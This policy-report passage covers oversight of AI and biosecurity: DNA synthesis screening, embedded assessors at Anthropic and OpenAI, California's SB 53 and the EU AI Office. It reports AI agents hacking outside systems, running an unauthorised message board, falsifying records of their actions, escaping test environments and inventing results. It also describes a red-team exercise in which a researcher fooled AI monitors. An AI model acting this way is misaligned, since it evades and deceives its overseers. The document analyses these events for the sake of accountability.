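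A national rule also doesn't bind suppliers abroad, but it can influence those that want to sell to the country's laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. About 70% of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the US, China and the EU, so rules in those three places would cover most of them. The current US policy applies only to buyers with federal funding, so it has less influence than a rule covering all US buyers would.

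Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that an attacker could still divide an order among several suppliers. Monrad and colleagues agree that checking whole genes is no longer enough by itself. Some tools can check shorter pieces, but a supplier can't see what its rivals have sold to the same customer. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection for suppliers that share such information.

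### Who would have to act

AI developers cannot make DNA suppliers screen their orders, but they can close some gaps alone. They can strengthen biology filters that are weaker than their rivals' and stop giving unvetted users access to models without such filters. They can also help suppliers directly. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without harming their function. Suppliers could use the mark to trace a design, but an attacker with an open-weight design tool could leave it out.

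In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rule would cost their companies little, because other companies would have to follow it. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, which is better evidence that suppliers want protection from rivals that don't screen.

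A DNA supplier that doesn't check sequences is failing individually, because the tools are cheap and many competitors already use them. The consortium members that shipped to an organisation with no laboratory also failed individually. But a supplier that does everything right may only send an attacker to a less careful rival, and it can't tell from its own records that an order has been split among several suppliers. Closing those gaps requires action by all suppliers, which two decades of voluntary schemes have not produced.

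Governments could therefore do the most, by extending the duty to every supplier and paying for enforcement. The US policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is assured. If NIST can't afford to test the screening services, the government will again have to take suppliers' word that they screen properly. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because some ways of making a dangerous pathogen don't require synthetic DNA.

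## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

AI developers' claims about their own safety need an independent check, just as DNA suppliers' screening software does. Outside assessors have tested models for years. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let some of them work inside the companies for weeks or months.

### What each level of access reveals

An assessor with access only to the public model can test whether its filters block dangerous requests, but can't see what the model could do for someone who got past them. A version without safeguards shows the model's full abilities, which is why Hong and colleagues used unfiltered models in their laboratory trial.

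Neither version shows how the company uses its models internally. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The paper argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using an unreleased model. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

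The attack on Hugging Face shows what each further level of access could add. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so tests of its public models would have missed that model. Internal records would have shown agents using a message board in May. Interviews with on-call staff could have established why they let a test continue on 27 June. An assessor who was at the company every day might have raised the problem before the tests restarted in July.

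Daily presence also lets an assessor test the company's defences. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic early in 2026, playing the part of a rogue model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that such an attack would be very hard for the models of the time. This conclusion is less reassuring now, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its reasoning. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

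### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

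Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, describes agreements that are narrower than that pledge. OpenAI gives each of four assessors a subject and the access it considers necessary for that subject. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

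| Assessor | Scope | Payment | Redaction and delay | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | None, but free use of models | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | Anthropic has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is planned | None, but free use of models | OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay | METR publishes independently |
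| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | – | As for METR, but OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks | None, but OpenAI pays for computing | As for METR | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
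| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | – | As for METR | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce faces the most serious restriction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish its results on it. An internal-only model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's management, but it won't be public.

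Apollo Research faces a different obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects employees from being misquoted, but it makes interviews less useful for finding unwelcome facts.

Both assessors negotiated the right to describe these limits in public, so readers will know when a company refuses. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

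Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the pledge.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The most substantial result so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI, and by how much. This matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress.

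METR's assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

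Since then the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was more confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

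Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has no product to sell, but is still much weaker than having evidence that other experts could examine.

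METR's access was most useful for checking Anthropic's own account. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, but it said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

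The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is below two. But the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than 0.03, and a reader of the public report would not have guessed that Anthropic was so close to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

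Five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have prompted the announcement, though Anthropic already had private doubts in August.

METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the previous risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it.

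### The frontier risk report

METR also compared evidence from several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

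The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, invented results or hid what they had done. METR graded each case on how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived people. The cases came from public documents, METR's own tests and private reports from companies, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse cases. METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

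An occasional assessment can correctly identify a danger without changing anything. METR published the report in May and expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months. The same month, OpenAI's agents set up their first unauthorised message board. METR could not have seen it, because its assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI had taken part in the study and could read the warning, yet its staff let agents with a message board keep running on 27 June.

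The companies could not veto the report, but METR gave them other protections. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it made some of these choices partly because it needs good working relationships. The public therefore learned about the industry's general condition but not which company was the most careless, which is what a customer or regulator would most like to know.

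### Consent, conflicts and secrets

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

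Anthropic's October terms, which came a month after Gyges's article, address only part of this concern. They let an assessor publish without approval, which makes it more independent than Gyges feared. But METR knows that Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

The financial conflicts are smaller. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free computing that would be expensive to replace. Goodfire is harder to regard as a check on OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

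Expertise is scarce, so METR is involved almost everywhere. It assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, advises the European Union's AI Office and receives funding from UK AISI. If METR misses a risk, several supposedly separate checks may miss it too. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is not the immediate problem. People who can assess a frontier model mostly learn how at a frontier company, so a strict ban on past or social connections would exclude many of them. Longer waiting periods before someone assesses a former employer would be more practical.

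Companies also have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic argues that full publication could help malicious users or expose commercial details, and that trusted assessors can study the evidence and report their conclusions. But secrets can also leak from assessors. METR (2026) says it restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

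These arguments justify keeping some evidence from rivals, but not letting the company choose what to remove. A regulator that could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality could check whether the redactions were fair without revealing the secrets. Transluce's report to OpenAI's safety committee is a weaker form of this arrangement, because the committee belongs to OpenAI's own parent organisation.

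### Investigators with legal powers

Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out bank examiners' legal powers. In the United States, examiners can inspect a bank's records without its consent, and their agencies can order changes and impose fines. These powers help only if the agencies use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

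Air-accident investigators are a closer model for incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board can take possession of wreckage and compel people to testify. It uses the manufacturer's engineers for their expertise but runs the investigation itself and publishes the probable cause. It can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It makes recommendations, and a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, decides whether to enforce them.

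METR wants similar investigations of serious AI incidents, though it asked companies to arrange them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's July proposal. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they deceived anyone and whether they might have done something worse. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

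To find out where a model's behaviour in an incident came from, outside assessors would need to run the model, recreate the conditions of the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough method would be to remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months. The much shorter August investigation at OpenAI explained the agents' motives better than the origins of those motives.

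### Accredited auditors

A government could also require companies to hire auditors that meet a public standard. Brundage, who wrote in 2024 that no frontier laboratory was ready for more advanced AI, later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. Insurers and customers could ask for a particular level, which could create demand for audits before any law requires them.

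Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes audits in which the developer makes a specific safety claim and the assessor tries to verify or disprove it. This makes it harder for a company to pass by supplying a mass of documents that prove nothing in particular. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a first standard for assessors' working conditions, which Transluce will use to report the terms it worked under at OpenAI.

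State legislators have considered giving such auditors an official role. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This protection would be a strong incentive to take part, but dangerous if certification were easy to get.

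Companies might easily get a weak safety case approved if they could choose their auditor. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of approving a weak case. A company that must accept the first verdict has a 20% chance of approval. If it can quietly try all five, and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors, or by requiring companies to disclose every audit they start. It could also pay for the audits through a levy on developers, so that auditors' income didn't depend on pleasing the companies they audit.

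### Who would have to act

Individual companies could close some of these gaps on their own. OpenAI could give its assessors the access that Anthropic gives METR, and let Transluce publish its findings on internal models with technical secrets removed. Anthropic accepted similar terms without waiting for its rivals. Both companies could also promise assessors a fixed period of access that they can't cut short after a bad report.

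Competition makes Anthropic's redactions harder to fix. If the redacted evidence would speed up other developers, publishing it would help the company's rivals and perhaps increase the danger. No company can solve this alone, but a government body with the right to see the evidence could. The same body could also examine the companies that don't invite outside assessors, which may need it most.

Without the knowledge assessors provide, a regulator would struggle to decide what to order. But assessors can't give orders or impose penalties. If METR staff had been at OpenAI on 27 June, they could have told the managers that the agents' message board was a serious warning. With terms like Transluce's, they could also have gone to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the test.

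## California's law on frontier AI

Assessors such as METR work inside AI companies by invitation, but California requires companies to disclose some information. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US law written for developers of frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics disliked the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its rule that cloud companies check their customers' identities. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, drew on their recommendations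 for SB 53.

### Who is covered and what they must do

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps), including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach that threshold in about 116 days.

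A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

| Duty | Which developers | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large | Frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All, but only large ones must include risk assessments | Frontier models |
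| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Frontier models; reports on others are voluntary |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All | Frontier models |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All, but only large ones must provide an anonymous internal channel | Any general-purpose model |

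The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses internally, including the risk that these models get around oversight. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years.

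Companies have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to Cal OES only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

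Developers can't punish safety staff for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it in September 2025, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is too strong, because other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal has weaker protection.

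Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue doesn't count as large. It still has to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to do so.

### How "trust but verify" works

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the thinking behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

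So far California has relied on AI companies' own accounts much more than it has checked them. Cal OES receives documents, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model, inspect a laboratory or demand the records behind a summary. A company's framework has to describe its approach to outside assessors, but the company doesn't have to hire any. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but he says they have produced little from OpenAI. Singer and colleagues themselves think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents.

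Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. The attorney general can much more easily prove that a company broke a pledge to halt development at a measurable threshold than a pledge to take "appropriate" action. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wanted the leading companies to make their thresholds measurable, but SB 53 makes doing so slightly riskier. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would remove this problem.

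### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
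2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

The first and third clearly don't fit. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

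The second depends on the meaning of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. OpenAI's agents did the last two, but the reported damage was far less than $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the tests carried a risk of a billion-dollar loss, and that even a small harm from them is enough for that risk to have materialised. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only if a catastrophe occurs.

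The fourth fits best because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its monitors see, so the agents weren't deceiving it to get around monitoring. It is also debatable whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer decides whether to file a report, so it has to answer that question first.

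All four definitions apply only to models above the computing threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on this threshold. He works for a rival of OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily check his claim because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret. If he is right, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack under SB 53 even if it had killed someone.

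Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is uncertain, because SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ threshold for models trained from scratch.

The gap is partly deliberate. The amendments of September 2025 limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. The whistleblower rules are broader and set no computing threshold for the model. An OpenAI safety employee might therefore have had legal protection for reporting a danger that OpenAI was not required to report.

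Even if near misses counted, 15 days would often be too long to wait for a report. OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access around 26 May, so a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. But a report on the scanning that staff discovered on 27 June would not have been due until 12 July, the day after the break-in.

SB 53 contains the beginnings of the shared warning channel that Hugging Face lacked. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. If Hugging Face had done so on 16 July, Cal OES could have asked every large developer to search its logs for the attack. But SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to make such a request or developers to answer it.

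### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is comparable to the threshold in SB 53.

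Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably are above it. But most of SB 53's duties apply to particular models, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, cover it in its framework or report incidents involving it. Anthropic may do these things voluntarily, but SB 53 was supposed to make them compulsory for the most capable models.

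A company that keeps every model below the threshold has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are. Better training methods make it easier every year to build capable models within that limit. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach today and the requirement falls by two-thirds a year, a developer could reach it with 10²⁶ operations next year, which is no longer above the threshold, and with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after.

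McCandlish said that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. In this example, the lower threshold would keep the model covered for about two more years. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the change would probably newly cover more of Anthropic's models than most competitors' models. That makes the proposal more credible, but any fixed number will go out of date.

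McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much they speed up research. A model's abilities are more closely tied to its danger than the computing power used to train it, but a company can't be sure of them until it has trained and tested the model, whereas it can plan its computing use in advance. A combined rule could cover any model that exceeds a computing threshold or performs well enough on a set of dangerous tasks. The state would then need people who can test models on those tasks.

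California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which models are covered. Outsiders mostly can't do this now, because few companies publish figures like Anthropic's.

### The first year

The public doesn't yet know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES isn't due to start producing anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027. The attorney general has to produce a similar summary of reports from employees. According to Mission Local, state lawmakers said it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law.

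In its clearest public decision about SB 53 so far, California found that the largest known incident did not qualify under the law. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws instead.

Expertise is probably the state's main constraint. SB 53 gave Cal OES new duties without setting aside money for them, so the agency's capacity depends on the state budget. California has started to hire. According to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES. But two of its other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the state for the same few experts.

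A small staff can read quarterly summaries, but it would struggle to investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### New York, Illinois and the patchwork objection

Many technology companies and investors oppose state regulation, arguing that it could make the US less competitive, according to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*. They also fear that each state will have its own definitions, forms and deadlines.

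The patchwork of state laws is small so far. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the Illinois law, S.B. 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published frameworks. In October 2025, MultiState (2025) said New York's governor might request amendments to bring her state's bill closer to California's law, and she later did so.

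New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. As agreed in December 2025, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining banks and insurers. If OpenAI's discovery of 27 June had counted as an incident, under a 72-hour deadline the company would have had to report it by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in.

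A company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so this difference adds little work. Different definitions would be more expensive, because lawyers would have to assess each incident under each state's law. The patchwork objection would be much stronger if one state banned something that another required, but disclosure rules rarely conflict in that way.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

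Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which is called pre-emption. The Decoder reports that Senator Ted Cruz is promoting national policies that could override state AI laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the Justice Department also has an AI Litigation Task Force that targets California's laws, among others. The task force can't repeal SB 53, but it can ask a court to strike it down. Unless Congress passes a law that conflicts with SB 53, the task force would need an argument other than pre-emption, such as that SB 53 unconstitutionally burdens trade between states.

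National rules would be better in principle because they would cover every US developer, and the federal government has far more technical staff and access to intelligence. But overriding the state laws without replacing them would make many of these disclosures voluntary again. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it preferred federal rules but didn't want to wait for them.

Under SB 53, Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least as strict as California's. A company that chooses this route breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Congress could use the same approach, setting a national minimum and letting companies file a single report that covers every state. This would reduce developers' paperwork while letting states keep their enforcement power.

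### Paperwork and weak penalties

Another objection is that SB 53 produces documents without making models safer. Moses points out that companies write most of the required disclosures themselves and that no rule sets a standard a model must meet before release. AEI defends mandated transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

AEI's defence is reasonable for a first law. Before SB 53, a company could ignore its own framework, or publish none, without breaking any law specific to frontier AI. A duty to publish helps customers and journalists compare companies. It does much less to improve the companies that already publish, whose main weaknesses are vague thresholds and executives who can overrule safety staff.

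SB 53's fines are probably large enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but they would not be enough on their own to enforce a costly pause. According to the Assembly's analysis, the amendments of September 2025 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Suppose a company's framework requires it to delay a release, and the delay would cost $50 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would save money by breaking its promise unless a court counted 50 separate violations. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would give it further reasons to comply.

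*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Some companies now want the law strengthened. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but Mission Local reports that they have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack on Hugging Face.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The results appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would give the state most of the powers to verify that SB 53 lacks:

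- The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

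Wider incident reporting would address the clearest gap in the system in this case. OpenAI could have voluntarily told Cal OES about the warnings in May and June, and it was responsible for not doing so. But a company that reports openly is at a disadvantage unless its rivals have to report too. A rule for all developers should cover unauthorised access to outside systems, even when nobody is hurt, and require reports within days. Cal OES would also need the authority to question developers and the staff to understand their answers.

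California has passed two laws on AI audits, though neither requires developers to be audited. Moses describes the final version of SB 813 as a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers. The criteria for approving verifiers are due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, so it protects the developer less than certification would have under the original proposal. The other law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, starting in 2029.

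New powers may also arrive late. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. Legislators can make a law effective sooner if two-thirds of them vote to treat it as urgent.

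## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has many of the powers that California is considering. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and made the European Commission, its executive body, responsible for enforcing the rules on the most capable models. The Commission does this through its AI Office. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

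### Which models the Act covers

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. Unlike California, the EU can therefore cover a very capable model that took little computing power to train.

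Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

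The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change when enforcement begins for general-purpose models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the changes delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The changes also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Under the original Act, general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

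### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter turns the duties into steps:

1. Write a safety framework that sets risk levels and says who is responsible for what.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model. Every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
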